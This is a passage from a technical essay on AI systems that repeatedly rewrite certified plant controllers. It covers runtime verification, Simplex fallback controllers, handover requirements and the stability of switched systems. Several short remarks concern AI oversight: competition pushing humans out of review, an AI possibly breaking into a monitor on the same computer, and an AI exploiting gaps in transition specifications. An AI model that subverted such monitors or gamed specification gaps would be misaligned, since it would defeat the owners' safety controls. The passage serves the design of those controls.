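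Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence that will cure cancer, people may have no way to confirm that the resulting protein folds as predicted. Certificates remove part of this difficulty, because a small program can check that a controller keeps the water within its limits, but they don't explain why the AI chose this controller over the thousands of others that would have passed.

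Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally asks for permission. Cars apply stability control, factory robots move and trading programs buy shares without asking anyone, because human advice is usually impractical or adds too little. But many of these systems, such as stability control, follow rules that engineers wrote and tested beforehand. In Eslami and Yu's terms, they show autonomy without agency. They are good evidence that people will not approve individual commands, but weaker evidence that people will let an AI rewrite the rules unsupervised.

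In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compared several types of AI, and Katja Grace summarised the comparison for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign pursues long-range objectives by itself. Bostrom thought anyone planning to confine a genie tightly might do better to ask an oracle for blueprints. A certified controller is such a blueprint, so his comparison favours the artifact view. But he also thought each type could more or less do the work of the others, and an oracle whose blueprints go straight into service every hour is doing the work of a genie. Tool AIs did not reassure him much either, because he expected sufficiently capable software to come across dangerous plans while searching for solutions.

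Grace's notes add that checking in with an AI once a day might take little time even if it did an enormous number of tasks in between, but having to understand each of its decisions could make the process very slow. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues from this kind of delay that competition will push tools towards agency. The argument uses Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to the time that step takes. Suppose the AI and the checker need 10 minutes for a new tank controller and an engineer needs 50 minutes to read it. Making the AI and the checker infinitely fast would cut the cycle from 60 minutes to 50, while removing the engineer would cut it to 10.

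Gwern also expects people to check less as their trust grows, and to lose the skill to check well. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, the players at first chose most of the moves themselves and later mainly picked from the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit increasingly decided games. The example applies only partly to controllers, because everyone agrees on what it means to win at chess. An engineer who rejects a tank controller may be expressing a preference that the owners never wrote down, and that contribution still has value when the AI is better.

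The argument from competition applies to re-synthesis more directly than the others do, but its strength depends on the plant. The tank takes at least eight hours to drain, so its owner loses little by waiting 50 minutes for an engineer. A trading firm whose rivals act within microseconds cannot wait at all. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the trend toward agents. According to Gwern's summary, Drexler expected in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that specialised tool AI would instead win economically, despite the benefits of agency.

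### The engineering-firm objection

A pump manufacturer that collects fault reports and issues new software every spring also changes its product in response to how it performs. The manufacturer and its pumps together pass the causal test, and Kenton and colleagues use a firm as an example of an agent. Yet nobody would say the manufacturer operates the tank. If passing the test puts an AI in the control loop, then every firm with a maintenance contract is in the loop too, and the phrase no longer means much.

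I think the best reply is to concede that the manufacturer is an agent but deny that this alone puts it in the loop of a particular tank.

 What matters is how quickly it can respond, how much it can change and who else has to agree.

Whether re-synthesis is fast depends on how quickly the plant changes. An AI that replaces the controller hourly can intervene several times while the tank is draining, as a person at the controls could. The manufacturer's spring update comes after hundreds of fill-and-drain cycles, so it cannot be a response to any one of them.

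The manufacturer also writes one program for thousands of customers. It cannot tailor an update to a tank at 5.3 m with rain on the way, whereas the hourly AI writes for that situation. How much the AI can do with this knowledge depends on which elements it may change. An adaptive controller that adjusts one parameter every second within narrow bounds is faster than any re-synthesizing AI, but it has so little discretion that few engineers would worry about it.

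Approval is probably the biggest difference. The tank's owner can read the manufacturer's release notes, wait to see how other customers fare, or keep the old version. An insurer or regulator may also object. All of them have their own interests and can refuse for reasons that aren't in any specification. The proof checker is also independent of the AI, and harder to fool than any of them, but it can reject a controller only if the proof is invalid.

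A modified version of the example supports this reply. Suppose the manufacturer's staff read the tank's level every hour and sent new switching points, which took effect without the owner's consent. Most people would then say the manufacturer was operating the tank, even if a device on site rejected any setting that could cause an overflow. The comparison with a firm thus favours the artifact view when updates are rare and reviewed, and the agent view when they are frequent and automatic.

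The reply gives no threshold at which an AI enters the loop, and an AI may score high on one measure and low on another. But it shows owners more than one way to keep an AI out of the loop. An owner who needs a new controller every hour could let the AI choose among six that engineers have already read, which would reduce its authority from level 5 to level 3 without slowing it down.

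## The view that checking before execution matters more than being offline

Many control engineers take a position between these two. They can accept that an AI that keeps rewriting a controller helps run the plant, but they don't see that as the danger. They care that no change takes effect before it has passed a reliable check, and that a safe fallback is ready whenever the check fails. If both conditions hold, online verification, done while the plant is running, may protect the plant as well as a check made months earlier.

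### Optimization inside the loop

These engineers have long worked with controllers that do a lot of computing during operation. In model predictive control, the controller solves an optimization problem at every reading. It uses a model to predict how the plant would respond to different sequences of commands over the next few steps, then picks the sequence that best meets the control objective while staying within the plant's limits. It applies only the first command and repeats the process at the next reading.

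Suppose the tank has a variable-speed pump, a steady inflow of 0.3 m per hour and one reading an hour. The owner wants the level near 5 m and the pump near 0.3 m per hour, the rate that balances the inflow. Let $e$ be the level minus 5 m and $v$ the pumping rate minus 0.3 m per hour, so that each hour of pumping lowers $e$ by $v$. Looking two hours ahead, the controller minimizes

$$e_1^2 + e_2^2 + v_0^2 + v_1^2, \qquad e_1 = e_0 - v_0, \qquad e_2 = e_1 - v_1.$$

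The problem is easiest to solve backwards, starting with the second hour. The best choice there is $v_1 = e_1/2$, which adds $e_1^2/2$ to the objective. The first command therefore minimizes $1.5(e_0 - v_0)^2 + v_0^2$, which gives $v_0 = 0.6\,e_0$. If the pump cannot run at that rate, the controller uses the nearest rate the pump can reach.

When the level is 6 m, for example, the controller pumps 0.9 m per hour and plans to pump 0.5 m per hour in the next hour. An hour later the level is 5.4 m. The controller discards the old plan, solves the problem again and pumps 0.54 m per hour.

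An engineer could also have done all of this in advance and given the controller a table:

| Level $x$ at the reading | Pumping rate (m per hour) |
|---|---|
| Below 4.5 m | 0 |
| 4.5 m to 6.17 m | $0.3 + 0.6(x - 5)$ |
| Above 6.17 m | 1 |

This is explicit model predictive control. For any linear plant with a quadratic cost and linear limits, the solution divides into a finite number of regions with a linear formula in each. The number of regions can grow very quickly as engineers add limits or look further ahead, which is one reason many controllers solve the problem online instead.

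The solver and the table send the pump the same command at every water level. If computing during operation were enough to make something an agent, replacing the solver with the table would remove an agent from the loop without changing the water level. So the timing of its computation cannot make a re-synthesizing AI an agent.

But the two versions match only because the goal, the model and the limits are fixed, and re-synthesis may change all three. The engineer could allow for a few foreseeable changes by adding the inflow $w$ and the target level $r$ to the table, so that its middle row becomes $w + 0.6(x - r)$. Nobody could write down in advance how a frontier model would respond to every weather report, price list and maintenance note, or which new goals it might propose. The example therefore answers the objection that the AI computes while the plant runs, but leaves open the objection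 that the AI decides the plant's purpose.

### Certification at the last moment

*Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) proposed moving part of safety certification from the design office to the running system. Only automated calculations can be moved, because there is no time for human judgement while the system is running. One example was the configuration data for an aircraft's shared computers, which can run to 50,000 lines. There are too many possible configurations to test them all, but a program could check the one the aircraft is about to load.

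He extended the idea to controllers that software synthesizes during operation. Engineers already trust model checkers and similar tools at design time, so he asked why they should not trust them at runtime too. A runtime check might be more credible, because it only has to cover the states reachable from the present one, possibly for a limited time ahead, while designers have to anticipate every state the system could ever reach. The synthesis could also produce a certificate for an independent checker.

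For the tank, this can make the check trivial. If the level is 5.3 m, an hour of the heaviest inflow can raise it to 5.8 m and an hour of pumping in dry weather can lower it to 4.3 m, so any controller is safe for that hour. At 8.8 m the check is not trivial, because a controller that leaves the pump off could let the level reach 9.3 m.

Checking only a short time ahead can also miss an accident that has already become unavoidable. A car travelling at 50 km/h two metres behind a lorry has not hit anything, but it may be too late to avoid a crash. The check must therefore also confirm that the plant will end the period in a state from which a safe controller can take over. For the tank, any level from 1 m to 9 m is acceptable, because the original three-line rule is safe from there.

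Rushby left the models to design time, when engineers would still have to analyse them or the methods that construct them. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, added that runtime methods should not replace checks before deployment. He thought those checks worked well enough that accidents seldom happened under the conditions designers had anticipated, so runtime checks were most useful for software that adapts to unexpected conditions. He suggested writing the safety argument as a theorem,

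$$A_1, \ldots, A_n, S \vdash R,$$

in which the assumptions $A_1$ to $A_n$ and the design $S$ together imply the requirements $R$. Stating the assumptions lets software monitor some of them, but not all. In 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth restarted its air-data unit with two faulty accelerometers, although the restart algorithm assumed at most one. The autopilot then responded to essentially random data. Rushby thought that direct monitoring would not have been feasible in this case, because a system cannot always detect its own faulty components.

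Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, made the case for software that must run continuously and adapt by itself. Such software cannot go back to its developers for every change, so they wanted it to verify its own changes as it makes them. Their example is a medical service that analyses patient data and raises an alarm when necessary. The probability that an analysis leads to a failed alarm must not exceed 0.5 percent. The analysis itself fails 0.15 percent of the time, 12 percent of results call for an alarm, and the alarm service fails 4 percent of the time. The probability is then

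$$0.9985 \times 0.12 \times 0.04 \approx 0.0048,$$

which is just acceptable. If observations show that the alarm service now fails 5 percent of the time, the result rises to about 0.0060. The software then looks for another provider's alarm service that satisfies the requirement.

In this design, the assumptions about the world change during operation while the requirements stay the same. A statistical component estimates the new failure rates from observations. This is safer than the tank's daily arrangement, in which the AI that needs a proof also sets the expected inflow. Calinescu and colleagues' tools ran with acceptable delays on small and medium-sized systems, and the team hoped to extend the approach to larger ones by reusing earlier results.

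### Checking a car's path while it drives

Self-driving cars are the most developed example of this approach. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, give the basic reason for checking on the road: every traffic situation is different, and even grouping similar ones would leave too many to verify beforehand. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, had already tried an earlier version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. The fullest account is by Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. Their method works as follows:

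1. A planner proposes an intended path. It may be any planner, including a neural network, and it usually assumes that other road users will do what is most likely.
2. The verifier computes all the places that each of the other road users could lawfully occupy at each moment.
3. It finds the last point on the intended path from which the car could still escape a collision.
4. From that point it plans a fail-safe path, which brakes or swerves to avoid all of those places. The path must end in a state that the car can keep safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
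5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the intended path up to that point. If it fails, the car keeps to the last path that passed, including its fail-safe ending.

The proof is by induction. The car begins at a standstill, which is safe. In every later cycle it either receives a new verified path or continues on the old one, which is still safe. A late, broken or malicious planner can therefore make the car stop but not cause a collision, if the sensors and models are right and other road users obey the law.

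Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series, and the car avoided a collision in all of them. In one, they placed a foam car in its lane and used a deliberately bad planner, which chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s towards the foam car, then switched to its fail-safe path and stopped just in front. In other experiments it swerved onto the shoulder when a simulated car cut in and braked, and into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian whose movements were also simulated. The checks in these three situations took 13, 26 and 23 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a planner that updates its path 20 times a second and so has 50 milliseconds per cycle.

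Pek and Althoff recorded a human driving a 17 km route near Munich four times, then ran the checks afterwards to see how often the system would intervene in dense traffic. They report results from the drive with the most interventions. Of 6,157 attempts to verify the driver's current course, 6,056 succeeded. In the other 101 cases (1.64 percent), the car would have had to use a fail-safe path. Pek and Althoff examined each case by hand and judged 47 interventions justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car ahead or the sensor data were very uncertain. The other 54 were false alarms. In 33 of them, the model lacked right-of-way rules and so predicted that other cars would turn across the driver's path. The solver failed in 14, and missing map information caused the remaining 7.

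False alarms were rare, although they made up more than half of the interventions. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30 percent. A model without right-of-way rules predicts too many movements, which leads to unnecessary braking, whereas a model that left out a possible movement, such as a cyclist riding the wrong way, could lead to a crash.

The method does not depend on the quality of the planner. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) reports simulated tests on recorded urban scenes in which the planner was unaware of other road users, and the car still executed only safe paths. According to the Technical University of Munich's own account, *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the software looks three to six seconds ahead. To save time, it uses simplified models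 of road users. These can move more freely than real ones, so the predictions still cover everything a real car or pedestrian could do. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same kind of check to driving decisions made by a large language model and computes fail-safe paths in parallel.

### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture applies the same principle to whole controllers. It combines an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple verified controller as a fallback, and a monitor that selects which one controls the plant. It was originally meant to let factories replace control software without stopping production, which is very close to re-synthesis (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995). Their paper, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describes a manager who refused a proven process improvement because the last code change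 had shut the process down and cost thousands of dollars.

In their design, a new controller first runs alongside the old one. It receives live measurements, but the system only monitors its output. The new controller takes over once its output has settled, and the system can go back to the old one if the switch fails. They demonstrated the architecture with a computer balancing an upside-down pendulum and invited audience members to put bugs into the control software while it ran. The bugs could not make the control worse than it had been.

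Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, and a slow one has been proved correct. A timer and a simple test check the fast program, and if its answer is late or out of order, the slow program does the sorting. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the 747's control laws, by then in use for over 25 years. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

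For the tank, the original three-line rule can be the fallback. Suppose a new AI-written controller is due at noon but its proof is not ready until 12:40. Keeping the previous controller running, as the artifact view suggests, is not always safe. Its certificate may assume a dry forecast, with at most 0.1 m of inflow per hour until noon, so that it could safely leave the pump off until the level reached 8.99 m. If heavy rain starts at noon with the tank at 8.98 m, the level could be 9.03 m by 12:06. The fallback instead turns the pump on at once, and by 12:40 the level is between 8.31 m and 8.65 m. This costs the owner only 40 minutes of pumping, at a time when it may have been expensive.

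If the new controller fails its check, the fallback keeps running the tank until the AI produces a controller that passes. Even if that never happens, the tank stays within its limits, though the electricity bill may be higher.

Simplex also lets the owner run a controller that has no proof. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to build the monitor. Engineers find the states from which the fallback can keep the plant safe, then shrink that set by the furthest the plant can move in one step. In six minutes the tank level can rise by 0.05 m or fall by 0.1 m, so the AI's controller may issue any command while readings are between 1.1 m and 8.95 m. Outside that range, the fallback takes over. This needs one proof for the fallback and the monitor instead of 8,760 proofs a year.

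The saving lasts only as long as the fallback remains valid. The three-line rule is no longer adequate with the stronger pump or the fire service's 3 m reserve, so the owner needs a new fallback before making either change. That fallback probably should not come from the AI it is meant to guard against.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the fallback controller in advance. At each step, the unverified fallback controller proposes a sequence of commands, beginning with the one the main controller wants. The monitor accepts the sequence only if running it and then repeating its last command forever would keep the plant safe. If the check takes too long, the monitor abandons it and continues with the last sequence that passed. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the plant stays safe whatever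 the two controllers do, as long as the monitor is correct and starts with a safe sequence.

This suits a car, which can stop and stay where it is, but not the tank. A fixed sequence of pump commands cannot respond to the level, and uncertainty about the inflow widens the range of possible levels by 0.5 m every hour. After 16 hours that range fills the 8 m between the limits, so no fixed sequence is safe forever, and the tank needs a fallback that keeps reading the sensor.

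### The price of checking late

Offline verification can take three days, whereas Pek and Althoff's verifier had milliseconds. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, warn that precise predictions for nonlinear systems usually take too long to compute during operation, especially on small embedded processors, and that a missed deadline can undermine the guarantee. They therefore do most of the computation at design time. For a mobile robot, their monitor then needs 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. An hourly tank controller has much more time than a robot, though its proof may also be much harder.

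Predicting further ahead takes time and makes the system more cautious. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that a gentler emergency stop takes longer, so the verifier has to predict further ahead. The areas that other road users might occupy then grow, and the verifier rejects more paths. The paper compromises by braking at 4 m/s², which stops a car from 50 km/h in about 3.5 seconds. Braking half as hard would be more comfortable, but the verifier would have to predict about seven seconds ahead.

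Runtime checks also cover a narrower range of requirements than checks before execution. Rushby points out that monitoring can enforce only rules that something bad never happens, not rules that something good eventually happens. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer had given the right commands, but they never reached the pumps. A rule that the fuel should eventually move would never have triggered an alarm, because the fuel could always still move later. The rule becomes enforceable only if someone thinks to add a deadline, such as one pump activation per hour.

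Safety then depends on the monitor and the fallback. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating-system fault crashes the monitor or the fallback, the guarantee is lost. Sha therefore requires that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the fallback, and that the fallback always runs on time. An AI that can write control software may also be able to break into a monitor on the same computer, so separate hardware seems a sensible precaution.

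Even a fallback that works as designed can be wrong for the situation. In 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a major upset when their displays went blank. The display system was designed to treat a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset itself, but the roll was real. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought about such backups. One puts most of the verification effort into the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, while the other does not assume that the backup is safe. Flight 903 is a good reason to verify the backup for the emergencies in which it will have to work.

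Even a perfect check leaves most decisions to the system it checks. On the recorded drive near Munich, the verifier would have let the driver continue in more than 98 percent of cases. It kept the malicious planner from hitting the foam car, but on an open road the planner could still have driven the BMW to the wrong city. Similarly, the tank's monitor prevents an overflow but lets the AI keep the water level anywhere from 1.1 m to 8.95 m.

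## Whether a sequence of safe controllers is safe

A certificate covers one controller, starting from a state inside that controller's safe set. If the controller is replaced every hour for a year, there are also 8,759 handovers, which the certificates don't cover. The plant may be outside the new controller's safe set when that controller takes over. Switching too often can also drive the plant further and further from rest, even if each controller would bring it to rest on its own.

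### The tank at 8 m

Suppose the water authority lowers the tank's upper limit from 9 m to 7 m while the level is at 8 m. The AI writes a controller that starts the pump at 6 m and stops it at 2 m. Its certificate correctly proves that if the level starts between 1 m and 7 m, it stays in that range. But the proof does not cover a start at 8 m.

This controller would happen to do the right thing, because 8 m is above 6 m and the pump would run. Another controller with an equally valid certificate might not. If the AI had stored the pumping schedule as a table with entries from 1 m to 7 m, the program would find no entry for 8 m and might crash or leave the pump off.

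Even the best controller needs time. At full power the pump lowers the level by 0.5 m to 1 m per hour, depending on the inflow, so getting from 8 m to 7 m takes between one and two hours. If the new limit applies immediately, no controller can comply. The owner needs a period of grace, and also a transition requirement, a statement of what must hold between the old specification and the new one. For a tank that starts at a level $x_0$ between 7 m and 9 m, it could be:

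- The level stays between 1 m and 9 m throughout.
- It reaches 7 m within $2(x_0 - 7)$ hours of the handover.
- From then on it stays between 1 m and 7 m.

The new controller needs a proof of this as well as its original one.

With frequent re-synthesis, the deadline should be a fixed clock time rather than a period counted from each handover. Suppose the owner allows four hours from each handover instead of two. A controller that starts with the tank at 8 m can put off pumping for an hour and still meet the deadline in the heaviest inflow. If the AI replaces it after that hour, the next controller gets a new four-hour deadline and can wait too. In dry weather the tank could stay at 8 m for weeks, even though every controller came with a valid proof that it would lower the level to 7 m in time.

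Leaving the old controller in charge until the level drops is not reliable either. If the tank stands at 7.5 m with the pump off and no rain falls, the original rule keeps the pump off and the level stays there. *Switching Among Feedback-Linearizing Output Sets (Melds)* (2025) makes a similar point about a different class of controllers, that running each one for longer dampens the disturbance from switching but cannot compensate for incompatible targets.

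Relaxing a limit is easier because the old safe set lies inside the new one, so the handover can happen at any reading. *On Sampling Time and Invariance* (2025) describes the same asymmetry for controllers that hold each command for several time steps. Longer holds have smaller safe sets, so a plant can switch to a shorter hold at any time, but a controller has to drive it back into the smaller set before it switches to a longer one. *Automated Synthesis of Deterministic Cross-Domain Interfaces* (2026) handles this kind of asymmetry by applying a change to a heavier operating regime early and a change to a lighter one late. It allows for the worst transition in each direction, so individual transitions need no analysis. For the tank, this would mean starting to pump four hours before the 7 m limit takes effect, whatever the level, because a tank at 9 m may need that long.

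Some handovers have no guaranteed deadline. If the fire service asks for its 3 m reserve when the tank is at 2.2 m, the owner has to wait for rain, because the pump can only remove water.

A change in the plant can cause the same problem even if nobody changes the specification. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel et al., 2026) presents a method for automatically updating a shield, a program that replaces a controller's unsafe commands with safe ones, when the model of the plant changes. In the paper's test, the shield keeps a vehicle further from each obstacle than the vehicle's braking distance. Suppose a 1,000 kg vehicle approaches an obstacle at 10 m/s with brakes that exert 5,000 N. It needs 10 m to stop, so it is safe at a distance of 11 m. If the brakes have worn to 4,000 N, it needs 12.5 m, so at 11 m it is already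 outside the new safe set. The updated shield is correct, but it may have no safe command left to issue.

### Synthesizing the transition too

In the tank example, a person worked out how to get from the old specification to the new one, but software can do this too. In *Assured and Correct Dynamic Update of Controllers*, Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues (2016) pointed out that earlier automatic methods assumed the running system would eventually reach a state in which an update was safe. Their method, dynamic controller update, synthesizes a controller that steers the system to such a state. The group's longer paper, *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2020), presents the method for systems that have to operate continuously.

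The method works on plants that engineers can describe as a finite set of states and events, such as "go to location 8" and "arrived at location 8". The user supplies the old specification, the new one and a transition requirement. The software then searches for a controller that meets four conditions:

1. The old safety rules hold until the controller signals that they have ended.
2. The transition requirement holds throughout.
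3. The new specification holds from the moment the controller signals that it has begun.
4. Once the new program is installed, both signals eventually follow, along with any change of equipment or software modules.

Nobody knows in advance how long the synthesis will take, so the new controller must be able to take over from any state the old one might be in. The software therefore also maps each state of the old controller to the state in which the new one should start.

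Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel applied the method to drones in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021). In one example, a drone carries packages between three places and must never fly empty. While it is flying two packages to one of the places, C, the operator changes the destinations. If synthesis of the new controller finishes before the drone arrives, the controller keeps both packages on board because C is no longer their destination. If synthesis finishes later, the drone has already dropped them off and is carrying a different package. The same new controller handles both cases, starting from a different state in each.

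Zudaire and colleagues then added to the new mission a rule against carrying three packages at once. Under this rule, the drone cannot pick up the package waiting at C while keeping the two it already has. The new controller therefore completes the delivery at C under the old rules and switches missions afterwards. So installing a controller and adopting its specification can happen at different times. The tank's new controller could likewise take over at noon and keep the 9 m limit until the water falls to 7 m.

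The usual transition requirement is that the old or the new specification must be in force at every moment, which is sometimes impossible. In another example, a drone patrols the left side of a grid and must keep out of the right side, and the new mission reverses the two. The drone cannot cross without breaking one set of rules, so the synthesis finds no solution. Dropping the transition requirement would allow a solution, but the drone could then do anything between the two missions. Zudaire and colleagues instead permit a gap during which the drone must stay in the two bottom cells of the grid.

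They tested four mission changes, two of them on a real quadcopter. The last two columns show how long the software took to synthesize the original controller and the update.

| Change of mission | Aircraft | Locations | Original | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol moves to other areas, with new no-fly zones | Real quadcopter | 163 | 0.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Mapping area halved because the battery is draining too fast | Simulated aeroplane | 1,251 | 0.5 s | 1.8 s |
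| Fire lookout becomes a close search of one area | Simulated quadcopter | 1,834 | 0.3 s | 36.8 s |
| High patrol becomes a low search for red objects | Real quadcopter | 48 | 0.4 s | 15 s |

The updates took roughly 4 to 120 times as long to synthesize as the original controllers. Some of the extra time is probably due to the new missions themselves, but an update also has to work from every state the old controller could be in. Even the slowest took well under a minute, which is fast enough for hourly replacement on a plant this simple. Each trial used one drone, and Zudaire and colleagues checked only informally that it behaved as intended.

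A person wrote every new mission and transition requirement in these trials, and transition requirements can have gaps like any other specification. In the fire trial, the new controller made the drone spin around once between starting the new mission and loading its new software. No requirement forbade this. The spin was harmless, but an AI that looks for the most efficient acceptable transition could find more serious gaps.

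Zudaire and colleagues also drop the old mission's unfinished tasks by default, because an operator may need to abandon them. If a pending delivery still has to happen, the transition requirement must include it. If controllers were replaced every hour, a task that takes longer than an hour would have to be included at every handover until it was finished.

### Stable controllers that diverge together

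Frequent switching can destabilize a plant even if the specification never changes and each controller, left alone, would bring the plant to rest from any state. This can't happen in the tank example because the tank's state is a single number, and two controllers that each move the level steadily towards 5 m still do so when they alternate. It can happen only if the plant's state includes at least two quantities, such as a position and a speed.

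Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give an example that behaves much like a weight on a spring with a little friction. Let $x$ be the distance from the resting position and $v$ the speed. Under controller A,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -0.1x + v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -2x - 0.1v,$$

and under controller B,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -0.03x + v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -x - 0.03v.$$

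Controller A acts like a spring twice as stiff as B's. The weight starts at $x = 1$ and $v = 0$ with A in charge. After 1.11 time units it passes the middle at a speed of 1.27. If B takes over there, its softer spring lets the weight swing out further than A's would have. After another 4.71 time units, which is three quarters of a full swing, the weight is at a distance of 1.10 with $v = 0$. If A takes over again, the cycle repeats from slightly further out. Each cycle multiplies the distance by about 1.1, so after 25 cycles the weight swings more than ten times as far as at the start.

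Switching slowly enough prevents this. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that the switching only has to be slow on average. This means that any period of length $T$ contains at most $N_0 + T/\tau$ switches, where $\tau$ is the average dwell time and $N_0$ allows for occasional bursts.

The proof gives each controller $p$ its own measure $V_p$ of how far the plant is from rest. The measure is zero at rest and positive everywhere else. Two conditions must hold:

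- While controller $p$ is running, $V_p$ shrinks at a rate of at least $\gamma$, so after a time $t$ it is at most $e^{-\gamma t}$ times its starting value.
- At any one state, the measures of two controllers differ by at most a factor $\nu$. A switch doesn't move the plant, but it changes which measure applies, so the value can jump by up to this factor.

After a period $T$ with $N$ switches, the measure is at most $\nu^N e^{-\gamma T}$ times its starting value. Inserting the limit on $N$ gives

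$$V(T) \le \nu^{N_0}\, e^{-\left(\gamma - \frac{\ln \nu}{\tau}\right)T}\, V(0).$$

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero if

$$\tau > \frac{\ln \nu}{\gamma}.$$

Hespanha and Morse's theorem states only that some finite threshold exists, but this formula follows directly from the two conditions.

For the spring example, we can use $V_A = (2x^2 + v^2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $V_B = x^2 + v^2$. The first shrinks at a rate of 0.2 and the second at 0.06, so $\gamma$ is 0.06. Neither measure is more than $\sqrt{2}$ times the other, so $\nu$ is $\sqrt{2}$ and the threshold is about 5.8 time units. Della Rossa and Tanwani searched numerically for better measures and lowered the threshold to 5.47. The destructive cycle switches twice in 5.82 time units, so its average dwell time is only 2.91.

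They also proved that the weight comes to rest if each controller runs for at least 2.1 time units every time it is used. The destructive cycle meets that figure on average, but A runs for only 1.11. Someone who knows only that a plant gets 24 new controllers a day might therefore miss the danger, because two may have come a few minutes apart. Even if the plant eventually settles, a burst of switches might take it past a limit first. If $\nu$ is 2.2, five extra switches can multiply the measure by more than 50.

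### One margin for adaptation, delay and switching

An AI that helps run a plant may do more than switch controllers. It may keep adjusting the parameters of the current one, and it may act on old information. Eslami and Yu prove that these activities use up the same margin. In its simplest form, their condition is that

$$\lambda = \gamma - L\rho - \beta d - \frac{\ln \nu}{\tau}$$

must be positive. Here $\rho$ is the fastest rate at which the AI adjusts parameters, $d$ is the longest total delay, and $L$ and $\beta$ measure how much the plant suffers from each. The full theorem subtracts further terms for revising goals and for rearranging the control system. An AI that adapts quickly therefore has to switch more slowly.

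Eslami and Yu simulated a plant with two quantities and two controllers, using $\gamma = 0.609$, $\nu = 2.2$, $L = 0.8$ and $\beta = 2.5$. Without adaptation or delay, the dwell time must exceed $\ln 2.2 / 0.609$, which they give as 1.30 seconds. They then ran two cases with all three activities at once.

| | Stable case | Unstable case |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation rate | 0.15 | 3.5 |
| Delay | 0.03 s | 0.20 s |
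| Dwell time | 4.0 s | 0.4 s |
| Decay available | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Used by adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Used by delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Used by switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Margin $\lambda$ | +0.217 | −4.662 |

The plant settled in the first case and diverged in the second, which is consistent with the margins. But the unstable case is a weak test of the claim that the activities' effects add up, because its adaptation alone uses more than four times the available decay. A better test would combine an adaptation rate of 0.4, a delay of 0.08 seconds and a dwell time of 3 seconds. Any two of these fit within the available decay of 0.609, but all three together give a margin of −0.174.

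Even then, the theorem would not predict divergence, because its condition is sufficient but not necessary. A positive margin guarantees that the plant settles, but the plant may also settle when the margin is negative. Eslami and Yu call their condition conservative, yet they also describe the sign of $\lambda$ as a reliable early warning of instability. Two simulations with such different margins are not much evidence that it is reliable.

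The 1.30-second threshold has problems too. In separate simulations, Eslami and Yu looked for the dwell time at which the plant actually becomes unstable. With no delay, they report about 1.2 seconds in the text but about 1.35 in the figure caption. A boundary of 1.2 seconds is compatible with the theorem, but if it is 1.35, the plant diverges at some dwell times that are safe according to the theorem with these constants.

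The constants may well be wrong, because Eslami and Yu estimated them from the controllers' matrices instead of deriving them from measures that satisfy the theorem's conditions. They took $\gamma$ from the slowest eigenvalue of one matrix, which is the rate at which the plant eventually settles under that controller. But the simulated plant also has a term that depends on its delayed state. With no delay, this term adds to the matrix, and the slowest eigenvalue then gives a decay rate of about 0.10 instead of 0.609. With that value, the formula would require a dwell time of almost 8 seconds. So the close match between theory and simulation looks partly accidental. The theorem is unaffected, but an engineer could not safely set a real plant's re-synthesis interval from constants estimated this way. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that such constants may be hard to establish when a language model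 makes the decisions.

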